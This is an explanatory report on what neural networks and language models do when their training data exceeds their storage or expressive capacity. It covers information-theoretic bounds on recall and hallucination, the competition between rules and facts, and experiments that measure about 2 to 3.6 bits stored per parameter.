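# How neural networks generalise when their training data exceeds their capacity

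## What it means for training data to exceed a network's capacity

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in numbers that represent an image or a piece of text, passes them through a series of layers, and produces an output such as a label or a predicted word. To set the parameters, a training program runs the network on examples, measures the error of its outputs, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands or millions of times. Large language models are neural networks trained this way to predict the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word.

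Developers fix a network's number of parameters before training begins, and can then train it on as much material as they can collect. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, nearly 1,900 per parameter. A network of that size cannot store all of its training text word for word. What it does instead depends on how much of the text follows from general patterns and which of several limits the text exceeds.

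### Loss, memorisation and generalisation

Loss is the measure of error that training reduces. For a network that assigns probabilities to possible answers, the usual loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. This loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without bound as the probability falls towards zero. Training loss is the average loss over the training data, and test loss is the average loss over examples that researchers kept out of training.

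A network can reach a low training loss by storing answers or by finding the pattern behind them. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) gives everyday examples of both. Addition follows a rule, so storing every possible sum would be wasteful, but the name of the capital of France can't be worked out from other facts and has to be stored. English verbs require both, because "jumped" follows a rule and "went" is an exception.

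Generalisation means correct behaviour on cases that were not in the training data. Memorisation means retaining information about particular training examples beyond what the general pattern supplies. A correct answer to a training question could come from either. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that later gives the right number may have stored that line, or it may be able to do the arithmetic, and only testing it on questions from outside the training data can show which.

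### Counting facts in bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such answers can identify one of eight possibilities, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In general, identifying one of K equally likely possibilities takes log₂ K bits, so identifying one of ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

Suppose a network has to learn the last digit of the telephone numbers of 100 strangers. The digits are independent, so knowing 99 of them doesn't help predict the hundredth. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible lists of digits, and recording the correct one takes log₂ 10¹⁰⁰ = 100 × log₂ 10 ≈ 332 bits. No network design can get every answer right with fewer bits. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) calculate that a 160-bit memory has room for about 48 facts with ten possible answers each. Even this estimate is generous, because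 it counts only the bits needed for the answers, not those needed to record which question each answer belongs to.

Loss is also measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of 3.32 bits on each stranger, and one that is certain of the right digit has a loss of zero. The drop in loss, summed over all 100 strangers, measures how much information about the list has gone into the parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measures memorisation this way on random labels, where no general pattern could account for any of the drop.

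### Three limits

**Storage capacity** is the most information, in bits, that a trained network can hold about its training data. Birthdays, for example, use up capacity because a network cannot work out a birthday it has not stored. Each is one date out of 365, or about 8.5 bits, so the birthdays of a million unrelated people come to about 8.5 million bits, not counting the names. At the two to four bits per parameter that experiments have measured, they would fill a few million parameters.

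**Expressive capacity** is the set of functions that a network of given depth, width and precision can compute with any setting of its parameters. Depth is the number of layers, width is roughly the amount of information each layer can carry, and precision is the number of digits used in the arithmetic. A shell game with five cups is an everyday example of a task that tests this capacity. Someone reads out a long list of swaps and then asks where the ball is. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a paper on a language model of that name, has a version in computer code, in which five variables start with different values, a series of lines reassigns them, and the model has to give the final value of one.

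Almost all large language models are transformers, networks that process every position of their input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In the problem of finding the final order of some items after a list of swaps, each swap acts on the result of the one before, so a longer list means a longer chain of dependent steps, while the number of layers stays the same. Under a standard conjecture of complexity theory (that the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ), no transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem for lists of every length if it must answer at once. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey, describes how transformers gain power when they can write out intermediate steps and read them back.

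**Present ability** is what a model can do or learn now with a given training method, which may be less than its capacity allows. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. Standard training on questions and answers left it below 1% accuracy. The same architecture reached 100% when the training data at first included the intermediate calculations, which the researchers then removed a few at a time. This shows that suitable parameter settings exist and that standard training failed to find them. A 12-layer network also stayed below 1% under standard training, although Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95%.

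A network can struggle to learn even a trivial task that it is able to express. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes an artificial language in which every sentence is one symbol repeated. Transformers can provably express this language with a vocabulary of any size, but it became increasingly hard for a model with over 100 million parameters to learn as the vocabulary grew from about 1,000 symbols to 131,000. Training can also leave a model storing less than it could. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models stored half as much per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact as after 1,000.

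Tasks need different resources, so a model can reach one of these limits while remaining far from the others. Memorising a million birthdays takes a lot of storage but no calculation beyond looking up an entry. The shell game's rule fits in one sentence, so it takes almost no storage, but applying it takes many steps in sequence. Bai and colleagues' small network had enough storage and could perform enough computation for four-digit multiplication, but the usual training failed to teach it the task.

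Limits on storage and on sequential computation also have different remedies. Widening a network adds parameters and therefore storage. But *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves, assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory, that at fixed depth the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length to lift the limit on sequential computation. A developer who widens a failing model may therefore be adding storage it already had enough of.

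### Four outcomes of overload

Overload occurs when the training data requires more storage capacity or expressive capacity than the network has. Four things can then happen to the data, and a single network may show all four on different parts of it.

| Outcome | What becomes of the material | Identifying observation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared rule | One pattern takes the place of many separate examples | Right answers on cases kept out of training |
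| Distortion | The network stores or reproduces the material in altered form, usually closer to a common pattern | Wrong answers that match a common pattern more often than chance would produce |
| Omission | Part of the material leaves no trace | Answers no better than guesses, even in the original wording |
| Brittle memorisation | The network stores a response that depends on the trained wording | Right answers in the trained wording that fail under paraphrase |

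Producing "goed" instead of "went" would be a distortion. In language models, the usual candidate for a distortion is a famous name given in place of an obscure one. In experiments from *Popular but Wrong* (2025), roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer, such as a better-known film director. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) also reports that more frequent knowledge tends to displace less frequent knowledge in a model's output.

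These percentages mean little without a baseline, since most alternatives to an obscure director are better known. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) provides one for a set of questions about scientists. The wrong candidate was the more famous of the two in 61.3% of all the questions, but in only 45% to 57% of those that the models got wrong. The errors followed more specific associations, such as a link between a person and an institution or an award, rather than fame itself. A familiar wrong answer also does not prove that storage was full. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* mentions well-known brainteasers that researchers altered to make them much easier. Models often still gave the familiar solution, even though the new wording was in the prompt and they did not need to have stored anything about it.

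Omission and brittle memorisation both appear as wrong answers on an ordinary quiz. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated them using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and counted the fact as encoded if the model usually supplied the answer. They then asked for the same fact in other phrasings and in reverse. For example, a model might name the Boardwalk club when asked where Oasis played its first concert, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk.

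The strongest models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning. Brittle storage is therefore common even in models that had room for nearly all the facts tested. Connecting it with overload requires varying the load, which Wang and colleagues did by training models on growing numbers of invented facts. They found that models began to fail on paraphrased questions at a lower load than on direct ones.

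When a network fails to complete the original passage, it may have dropped the fact for lack of capacity, or the fact may never have been in its training data. Only a researcher who knows the training data can call the failure an omission.

### Why a large corpus need not overload a network

The count of 15 trillion tokens in Morris and colleagues' example overstates how much a network must store, because text is redundant. Grammar, common phrases and repeated facts make most tokens partly predictable from the ones before them, so a network that has learned these patterns needs to store only what they don't predict. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with facts that each help answer several questions. If each fact answers ten questions, a model can answer 2,500 questions by storing 250 facts. In their experiments, this kind of structure let a model handle more questions before its errors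 rose.

A rule can save much more. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round at a prime as hours do on a clock. For the prime 113 there are 12,656 possible questions. The networks trained on half of them, and memorising those answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye estimate that such networks would need about 55,000 parameters to store that much. The smallest networks that mastered both the training half and the unseen half were slightly smaller, so they must have learned something more compact than the table of answers.

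One explanation for such results, which Morris and colleagues mention, is that a network without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, and this sharing produces a general rule. Song and Ye's results show that a network can learn the rule without being short of room, at least on this task. Somewhat larger networks, which could store the whole training set, also learned the rule without first memorising the examples. This happened at sizes where learning the rule took fewer training passes than memorising an equal amount of random data.

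Some training data, such as arbitrary facts, does not compress at all. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that a general rule cannot replace the arbitrary facts to which it applies, and prove that rules and facts take up the same limited capacity for information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, after 100 passes through it. If a language model is short of storage, its recall of rare and arbitrary facts should suffer well before its grammar or arithmetic does.

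### Why the classical worry is the opposite case

Textbook warnings about memorisation concern networks with too many parameters for too little data. A curve with enough adjustable terms can pass through every point on a graph, including the measurement errors, and then miss the next point badly. This is overfitting, which Google's introductory course page *Overfitting* identifies by a divergence between the loss on the training data and the loss on fresh data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes experiments from 2017 that showed this warning to be too simple, because networks large enough to fit completely random labels still generalised well when the labels were real.

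An overloaded network cannot fit all of its training data, so its training loss stays above the level that perfect storage would give. As Farné and colleagues summarise it, classical theory guarantees generalisation only for models that lack the capacity to memorise arbitrary labels. The guarantee is that errors on new data will be close to errors on the training data, and both can be high. Xu and colleagues point out that a language model can therefore have a small gap between the two losses and still make many false statements about individual facts. Between overloaded networks and those with capacity to spare is the point at which a network can only just fit its data. Test error can rise there before it falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

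Theory can give the lowest error that any learner with a given number of bits can achieve, but it cannot show that real networks achieve it. In experiments on small networks, researchers can set the load exactly. Studies of released models use realistic data, but the true load is unknown. Work on curricula, teacher models, reinforcement learning and remedies shows how much of a failure is due to the training method and how much to the network.

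## Theory: the best a learner with too little memory can do

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses a counting argument to prove that a learner with finite memory must make mistakes on a long enough list of arbitrary facts. The argument doesn't establish how many mistakes are unavoidable or where they fall. Later work answers both questions for ideal learners, which make the best possible use of every bit of memory. The answers depend on the task. An ideal learner that must pick from a fixed set of answers gets many of its facts wrong. One that must judge whether statements are true can recognise every fact, but it also accepts some falsehoods.

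### The coverage-compression bound

Wang and colleagues consider a set of N questions, each with K possible answers. The correct answers are random and independent, so none of them offers a clue to another. A learner sees the correct answers to M of the questions, compresses them into at most B bits, and then has to answer a random question from the full set. Its average error E satisfies

E ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

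The second term covers the questions whose answers the learner never saw, which are a fraction 1 − M/N of the total. The learner can only guess at these, so it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K, and extra memory does not help. The first term covers the facts it did see. It has B/M bits for each of them, and δ(r) is the lowest error rate any learner can achieve with r bits per fact. δ(r) is zero when r is at least log₂ K, the number of bits needed to store one answer exactly. With fewer bits, the learner makes errors even on facts it saw.

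The value of δ comes from the rate-distortion function, a standard tool of information theory. This function, R(D), gives the fewest bits per fact with which a learner can keep its share of wrong answers down to D:

R(D) = log₂ K − h₂(D) − D × log₂(K − 1)

where h₂(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

The formula comes from counting lists of answers. There are K^M possible lists of correct answers, and a learner that makes no errors needs a different stored list for each. A learner that may get a fraction D of the answers wrong can use one stored list for every true list that differs from it in about DM places. There are about 2^(M × h₂(D)) ways to choose those places and (K − 1)^(DM) ways to fill them with other answers. Dividing K^M by the product of these two counts gives the number of stored lists the learner needs, and the base-2 logarithm of that number, divided by M, is R(D). With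 ten possible answers, R falls from 3.32 bits at zero error to zero bits at 90% error, which is the error rate of random guessing.

The bound holds because a memory of B bits has at most 2^B states, so it can carry at most B bits of information about the M answers. The learner works out its replies from this memory, and calculation cannot add information about the answers. Claude Shannon proved that replies with error rate D must carry at least M × R(D) bits. R(D) is therefore at most B/M, so the error on seen facts is at least δ(B/M). Averaging over seen and unseen questions gives the full bound. As M grows, the best codes come arbitrarily close to the bound.

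### Why a rough record of everything can beat an exact record of a little

Wang and colleagues work through a case with 5,000 questions, ten possible answers and 160 bits of memory, enough to store about 48 answers exactly. The table compares the lowest possible error on seen facts with the error of a simpler learner that stores 48 facts exactly and guesses the rest.

| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Lowest error on seen facts | Error on seen facts with 48 stored exactly | Lowest total error |
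|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 0.011 | 0.036 | 0.891 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.275 | 0.468 | 0.888 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 0.653 | 0.814 | 0.875 |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 0.787 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.831 |

As the learner sees more facts, it recalls each one less accurately, but its total error falls. Both happen because even a badly stored fact is easier to answer than an unseen one. As the number of seen facts rises from 50 to 500, the lowest error on seen facts rises from 0.011 to 0.653, and the lowest total error falls from 0.891 to 0.875.

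With 500 facts, the learner that stores 48 exactly gets those right and guesses about 45 of the other 452, for a total of 93. An ideal learner with the same 160 bits gets about 170 right. A smaller case shows how this is possible. Suppose a learner has one bit of memory for three yes-or-no facts. If it stores one answer and guesses the other two, it gets two right on average. It does better by storing the majority answer and giving that for all three, because its one bit then helps with every question. It gets all three right a quarter of the time and two right otherwise, an average of 2.25.

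The same thing happens with 500 digits. The learner's design can include 2^160 lists of 500 digits, and the learner then only has to store which list fits the facts best. A typical list matches the correct answers in 50 places, but the best of the 2^160 matches them in about 170. R(D) is also convex, so concentrating the memory on some of the facts never beats spreading it over all of them. This assumes that every question is equally likely. If people asked about some facts far more often than others, a learner would do better to give those facts more memory.

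The ideal response to this kind of overload is what this report calls distortion, rather than omission. With many random facts, an ideal code spreads its wrong answers evenly over the alternatives, so a drift towards popular answers like famous names would need another explanation, such as regularities in real facts.

Removing the last errors takes a disproportionate amount of memory. For 1,000 facts, raising the memory from 640 to 2,560 bits lowers the minimum error from 0.531 to 0.096. Eliminating the remaining error takes about 760 more bits, nearly a quarter of the 3,322 bits that exact storage requires.

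### Tests on fine-tuned language models

To test whether real models behave this way, Wang and colleagues invented facts that each link a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned (trained further) Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on these facts. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small added set, called the adapter. A setting called the rank determines how many parameters the adapter has. Each run made ten passes through the facts, with every fact in two wordings.

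The table gives the error on direct questions, where guessing would give 0.9. The numbers in brackets estimate how many facts the model recalled, assuming it guessed the rest.

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.052 (480) | 0.032 (490) | 0.021 (500) |
| 2,048 | 0.118 (1,780) | 0.047 (1,940) | 0.030 (1,980) |
| 8,192 | 0.704 (1,780) | 0.382 (4,720) | 0.105 (7,240) |
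| 28,672 | 0.884 (510) | 0.862 (1,210) | 0.712 (5,990) |

The error rises with the number of facts, and a higher rank delays the rise, as the bound predicts. The number of facts recalled fits an ideal learner much less well. With a rank-4 adapter, the model recalled about 1,780 facts whether the researchers taught it 2,048 or 8,192. An ideal learner with just enough memory to match the result on 2,048 facts would have had an error of about 0.54 on the larger set, but the researchers measured 0.70. At 28,672 facts, the number recalled fell to about 510. An ideal learner never has to recall fewer facts when it is taught more, because it can ignore the surplus. Here the surplus seems to have interfered with facts that the adapter had room for.

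Wang and colleagues also tested reworded questions on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model. With 512 facts, its error was 0.035 on direct questions and 0.152 on paraphrases. With 8,192 facts, these errors rose to 0.334 and 0.571, and the error was 0.626 on questions that expressed the relation between name and digit differently. On names the model had never seen, its error stayed close to 0.9 throughout. Paraphrases were harder even when the adapter had ample capacity, and the gap widened as the number of facts grew. The bound does not predict this sensitivity to wording because it treats each question as a single item with no alternative wordings.

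A last comparison measured how much structure helps. The error on 8,192 questions fell from 0.447 when each had an independent answer to 0.091 when the answers depended on only 820 independent facts. But the model did not get the full benefit of this structure. Its error was 0.563 on 28,672 questions that depended on 2,868 facts, far above the 0.083 it reached on 2,048 independent facts with one question each.

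### Judging whether a statement is true

The coverage-compression bound doesn't count the memory a learner needs to list the questions it has seen. In the example, recording which 50 of the 5,000 questions it saw would take about 400 bits, two and a half times its whole memory. A learner that always has to answer doesn't need this list. It can choose among 2^160 tables of answers to all 5,000 questions and keep the one that best fits the facts it saw, but then it can't tell which questions it has seen.

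Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat factual recall as membership testing, in which a learner decides whether a statement belongs to the set of true ones. Their model has a very large set of plausible statements, and a small random subset of them is true. After training on every true statement, the learner must give any statement a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is true. Limited memory is the only source of error, because the learner has seen every true statement and all the others count as false.

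Guo and Li measure error by log loss, which is −ln x when the learner gives confidence x to a true statement and −ln(1 − x) when it gives confidence x to a false one. They prove that, in the limit where falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, the minimum memory per fact equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's confidence scores on facts and its scores on falsehoods. This divergence measures, in bits, how strongly a typical fact's score sets it apart from the falsehoods.

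Only one arrangement of scores achieves this minimum under log loss. Every fact and a share q of the falsehoods get the same high confidence, and all other falsehoods get zero. With b bits of memory per fact, q = 2^(−b).

We can also derive this formula by imagining a long list of random rules, each of which accepts any given statement with probability q. A rule accepts all n facts with probability qⁿ, so the learner has to look through about (1/q)ⁿ rules to find one that does. Recording that rule's position in the list takes n × log₂(1/q) bits, or log₂(1/q) per fact. The rule still accepts a share q of the falsehoods, because the learner chose it only for accepting the facts.

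| Bits per fact | Share of falsehoods with the same confidence as facts | That confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 99.9% |

The last column assumes that training gives equal weight to the average loss on facts and the average loss on falsehoods. A larger memory makes these errors rarer, but it also makes the learner more confident in each one. There can still be many errors. If 10,000 of 10 billion plausible statements are facts, a learner with 10 bits of memory per fact accepts almost 10 million falsehoods. Storing the facts exactly would take about 21 bits per fact.

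No confidence threshold applied afterwards can remove this ideal learner's errors and keep the facts, because the learner gives every fact the same confidence as some falsehoods. A threshold low enough to accept the facts also accepts all of those falsehoods, and a higher one rejects every fact.

Guo and Li show that a learner that only has to accept or reject each statement can accept fewer falsehoods by forgetting some facts. By their formula, a learner with 2 bits per fact accepts 25% of falsehoods if it must recognise every fact, but only about 1.6% if it may forget half of them. As the set of possible statements grows, a learner that accepts no falsehoods would need unlimited memory or would have to reject everything. A real model does not give every fact the same score, so moving its acceptance threshold can trade one kind of error for the other, but it cannot beat the limit set by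 memory.

### How close trained networks come

Guo and Li first tested the theorem on small transformers, with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, that they trained from scratch. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the falsehoods were other random strings. As predicted, the networks gave some falsehoods the same high confidence as the facts. In the main comparison, the scores separated facts from falsehoods by about 12% more bits than an ideal learner would need for the same losses.

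The match was weaker under some conditions. When training put little weight on facts, the scores of both groups spread out instead of forming the predicted peaks. The excess over the ideal also grew to 40% or more when facts made up 30% of all strings, which is far from the theorem's assumption that facts are rare.

The second test used LoRA on Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. In each run, Guo and Li taught it either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. They made plausible false ISBNs by keeping real opening digits, randomising most of the rest and recalculating the final check digit. The twelve runs used 14% to 22% more bits than the minimum. Runs with ISBNs did no better than runs with random numbers, although the model's earlier training could have taught it how ISBNs begin. That training made learning faster but did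 not noticeably change the final balance of errors.

These experiments support the predicted pattern of errors for networks trained directly to separate true statements from false ones. A language model learns mainly by predicting text, and its training does not include a fresh random sample of false statements at every step, so the result may not carry over unchanged to text generation.

The measurements also suggest that part of the failure in the tests with invented names and digits came from too little training and not from a full memory. Guo and Li's rank-4 adapters had about 209,000 parameters and stored 0.17 bits in each, or roughly 35,500 bits in total. Their rank-2 adapters had half as many parameters but stored 0.27 bits in each, or roughly 28,000 bits, so halving the parameters removed only about a fifth of the stored information. The digits for 8,192 of Wang and colleagues' facts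 come to about 27,000 bits. Guo and Li's rank-2 adapter on the 2-billion-parameter model stored about that much after 80 passes through its data, whereas Wang and colleagues' rank-4 adapter on the 8-billion-parameter model recalled only about a fifth of the 8,192 facts after ten passes. The comparison is inexact because the tasks differ.

### Rules and facts under one budget

Both theorems deal with facts that have no pattern. Xu and colleagues' model adds general rules, which combine with basic facts that no rule can supply ("atomic" facts) to produce "composite" facts. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a rule about family relations gives the composite fact that Carol is Alice's grandmother.

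They prove that the information a trained model holds about its training data is the sum of three quantities:

- information about the rules;
- information about the atomic facts, given the rules;
- excess memorisation, which is information about which of the true facts happened to be in the training data.

A model needs the first two to answer correctly. Excess memorisation does not help, because it contains no information about which statements are true. A model that retains less of it has more room for facts. A gap between training loss and test loss is evidence of excess memorisation, and Xu and colleagues use the size of the gap to calculate the minimum amount present.

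The memory left after rules and excess memorisation is available for atomic facts, and it sets a minimum rate of false acceptances in the same way as in Guo and Li's theorem. Suppose a model has 40,000 bits and has to recognise 10,000 atomic facts. If it uses no bits for rules, it has 4 bits per fact and has to accept at least 1 in 16 falsehoods about them. If the rules take up 20,000 bits, it has 2 bits per fact and the minimum rises to 1 in 4.

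Xu and colleagues looked for this competition by training transformers with 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters on artificial networks of relations. Each network had 24,704 atomic facts and either 16, 256 or 6,400 rules, and the number of composite facts was held constant. They counted a false atomic statement as accepted if the model scored it at least as high as the lowest-scoring true fact. Models of equal size generally accepted more falsehoods with 6,400 rules than with 16 or 256. Larger models accepted fewer, and large enough ones accepted none.

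Competition for storage could explain this result, but so could the difficulty of learning rules from few examples. When half the training facts are composite, each rule has about 1,500 examples if there are 16 rules, but only about four if there are 6,400. The count of falsehoods depends on the lowest-scoring true fact, so failing to learn one composite fact could raise the count even if the model's storage of atomic facts had not changed. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative and did not measure how many bits the model used for rules and for facts.

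They also varied the share of composite facts in the training data. Small and medium-sized models generally accepted the fewest falsehoods at an intermediate share, and larger models were less sensitive to the share. A simple mathematical model in the same paper shows one way an intermediate share can work best. Its learner has to describe both kinds of fact with a single bell curve and can only choose where to centre it. Raising the share of composite facts moves the curve towards them and away from the atomic facts. To keep recognising both kinds, the learner has to accept a wider range of values, including more false ones. The best mixture reduces the number of false values accepted but cannot bring it to zero. The limit here is expressive capacity, since one curve of fixed width cannot match two separate groups, however many bits record its position.

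### When the network has room to spare

Farné and colleagues reach a more favourable result in their Rules-and-Facts model, which is separate from Xu and colleagues' similarly named work. Each training example is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. A hidden linear rule sets most of the labels, and coin tosses set the rest, which represent facts. The learner must apply the rule to new examples and reproduce the coin-toss labels from training.

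A linear learner cannot both learn the hidden rule and memorise the coin-toss labels well. If it finds the rule exactly, it gets half of those labels wrong, and adjusting its weights to fit them moves it away from the rule. Farné and colleagues then analyse kernel methods, which in this setting behave like networks with an infinitely wide, fixed hidden layer and a trained output. The linear part of such a network's response to its input can represent the rule, and the nonlinear remainder can store the exceptions.

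In one worked example, coin tosses set 10% of the labels, and there are about 2.2 examples for each number in the input. The best kernel reproduces every coin-toss label and gets 20.8% of new examples wrong. The lowest error that any learner could reach on the rule alone is 20.1%, so storing the coin-toss labels adds little error. This result depends on the right balance between the kernel's linear and nonlinear parts. Some other kernels achieve the same error on the rule only with regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes them get some of the coin-toss labels wrong. Kernels also fall behind the best possible learner as the data grows, because their error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, while the lowest possible error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number itself.

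A test with photographs gave a similar result. Farné and colleagues trained networks on 6,144 images, where the rule was to tell cats from dogs and the facts were random labels on 1,228 cars. They then froze each network's internal features and refitted only the output layer with different amounts of regularisation. With random, untrained features, networks refitted with the best amount for telling cats from dogs failed to reproduce many of the car labels. With the features that a four-layer network had learned, networks refitted with the best amount still reproduced every car label.

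This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' theorem, in which rules and facts share one memory budget. Learning a rule reduces the memory available for facts only when the budget is too small for both. Farné and colleagues study networks with capacity to spare, and the trade-offs they find come from the type of network and the regularisation. Their results show that poor recall of exceptions is not proof of a full memory, since the penalty on large weights can cause it in a network that has room for all of them.

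### Why the ideal errors differ

Wang and colleagues' ideal learner gets many of its facts wrong, while Guo and Li's recognises them all, because the two are scored differently. Wang and colleagues' learner has to give exactly one of K answers, and every wrong answer counts the same. Guo and Li's learner judges each statement separately, so it can accept several false answers to a question along with the true one. Log loss also penalises confident rejection of a true statement very heavily.

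The best way to use a memory for checking whether an answer is true can be a poor way to use it for picking the true answer. Suppose each fact has ten possible answers, only one of them true, and the memory has 2 bits per fact. A memory that accepts every true answer and a quarter of the false ones leaves an average of 2.25 false answers beside the true one, so picking at random from the accepted answers is right about 38% of the time. A memory designed for picking one answer can be right about 81% of the time with the same number of bits.

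Language models face a mixture of these tasks. They choose one continuation when they write, but they are trained with log loss over all possible next tokens, and developers may also want them to recognise when they do not know something. None of the theorems covers this combination, so we cannot safely infer from them whether an overloaded language model will mainly confuse its facts or mainly accept falsehoods.

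All the limits on storage assume that the facts have no patterns. When real facts do have patterns, as when a person's name is a clue to their nationality, a learner's wrong answers may tend towards the typical answer. The limits then apply only to the information that the patterns don't predict, and researchers would have to measure how much of it there is.

The theorems also don't determine how gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, divides a model's memory between rules, common facts and rare ones. Guo and Li argue that it learns common patterns first, because these reduce the loss most, and leaves the remaining capacity for rare facts. They cite an experiment on 400,000 invented personal profiles in which the largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in training. This result fits their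 argument, but four appearances could also have been too few for the model to learn a fact it had room to store.

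## Experiments that fill a network's storage

Theory gives the minimum memory an ideal learner would need, but not how much information a network stores in ordinary training. Researchers can measure this by training networks on random data, whose information content they know exactly, and adding data until the amount stored stops rising. Morris and colleagues did this and then repeated the experiment on web text, where a network can also learn general patterns.

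### Measuring memorisation by compression

Any model that predicts text can also compress it. With arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, a text to which the model gives probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make a shorter file. Morris and colleagues compare the file sizes under the trained model and under a reference model, which represents general knowledge of such data. The number of bits that the trained model saves on an example is its memorisation of that example:

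memorisation of x = log₂ [ max(p_trained(x), p_reference(x)) / p_reference(x) ]

Suppose a sentence takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained model. The trained model has then memorised 50 bits of it. If the reference model predicts the sentence better, the measured memorisation is zero. The comparison also helps separate memorised answers from those a model can work out, such as 2 to the power of 100. If the reference model can do the arithmetic, it already encodes the answer in few bits, so the trained model can save few bits.

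For web text, the reference was either a model of the same size trained on the whole text collection or a larger model. Neither describes English perfectly, so if the trained model has learned a general pattern that the reference lacks, the saving counts as memorisation. Random data avoids this problem, because the best possible prediction is to give every token the same probability.

### The ceiling on random data

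In the first experiment, Morris and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carried 11 bits of information, and each sequence carried 704 bits. They varied the number of different sequences in the training data and used models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each model trained for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences in each step.

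The networks memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of bits stored rose to a ceiling. A network with 6.86 million parameters reached 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. The ceiling rose roughly in proportion to the size of the network, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, though individual networks ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. The researchers tested this figure by using it to predict how much a network would store when they changed the sequence length. The predictions were off by 1.7% on average.

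The measured ceiling is a lower bound on storage capacity, because training may miss settings that would store more. One network stored about 3.6 million bits from most datasets but only 2 million bits from the largest, which had 8 million sequences. Each of those sequences appeared only about 256 times in training, and Morris and colleagues expect that the network would have stored more with further training.

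They also found that doubling numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised average capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the extra bits therefore held no training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead rounded the parameters of networks that had already been trained. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference to the knowledge stored, but rounding to 4 bits cut it from about 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

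### Why the estimates differ

Allen-Zhu and Li arrived at 2 bits per parameter by training networks on the biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Apart from the name, each person's details (gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer) come to 47.6 bits. The count leaves out the rest of the text, such as sentence structure. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, usually in fresh wording, the best networks stored just over 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best networks stored about 1 bit per parameter.

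*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) reports a lower figure, using 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits. Some sequences were far more common than others, as some words are in a language. The table compares these estimates with two more.

| Source | Data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | All information about the tokens, including partial knowledge | 3.6 |
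| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Information about names and personal details | 2 (1,000 exposures) or 1 (100 exposures) |
| *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* | Random facts of three tokens each | Facts in a set that the network recalls without a single error | 2.0 to 2.2 for larger sets |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Information about the labels, with deductions for confident errors | 0.8 |
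| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences of unequal frequency | Sequences with at least 90% of digits right | 0.5 to 1 |

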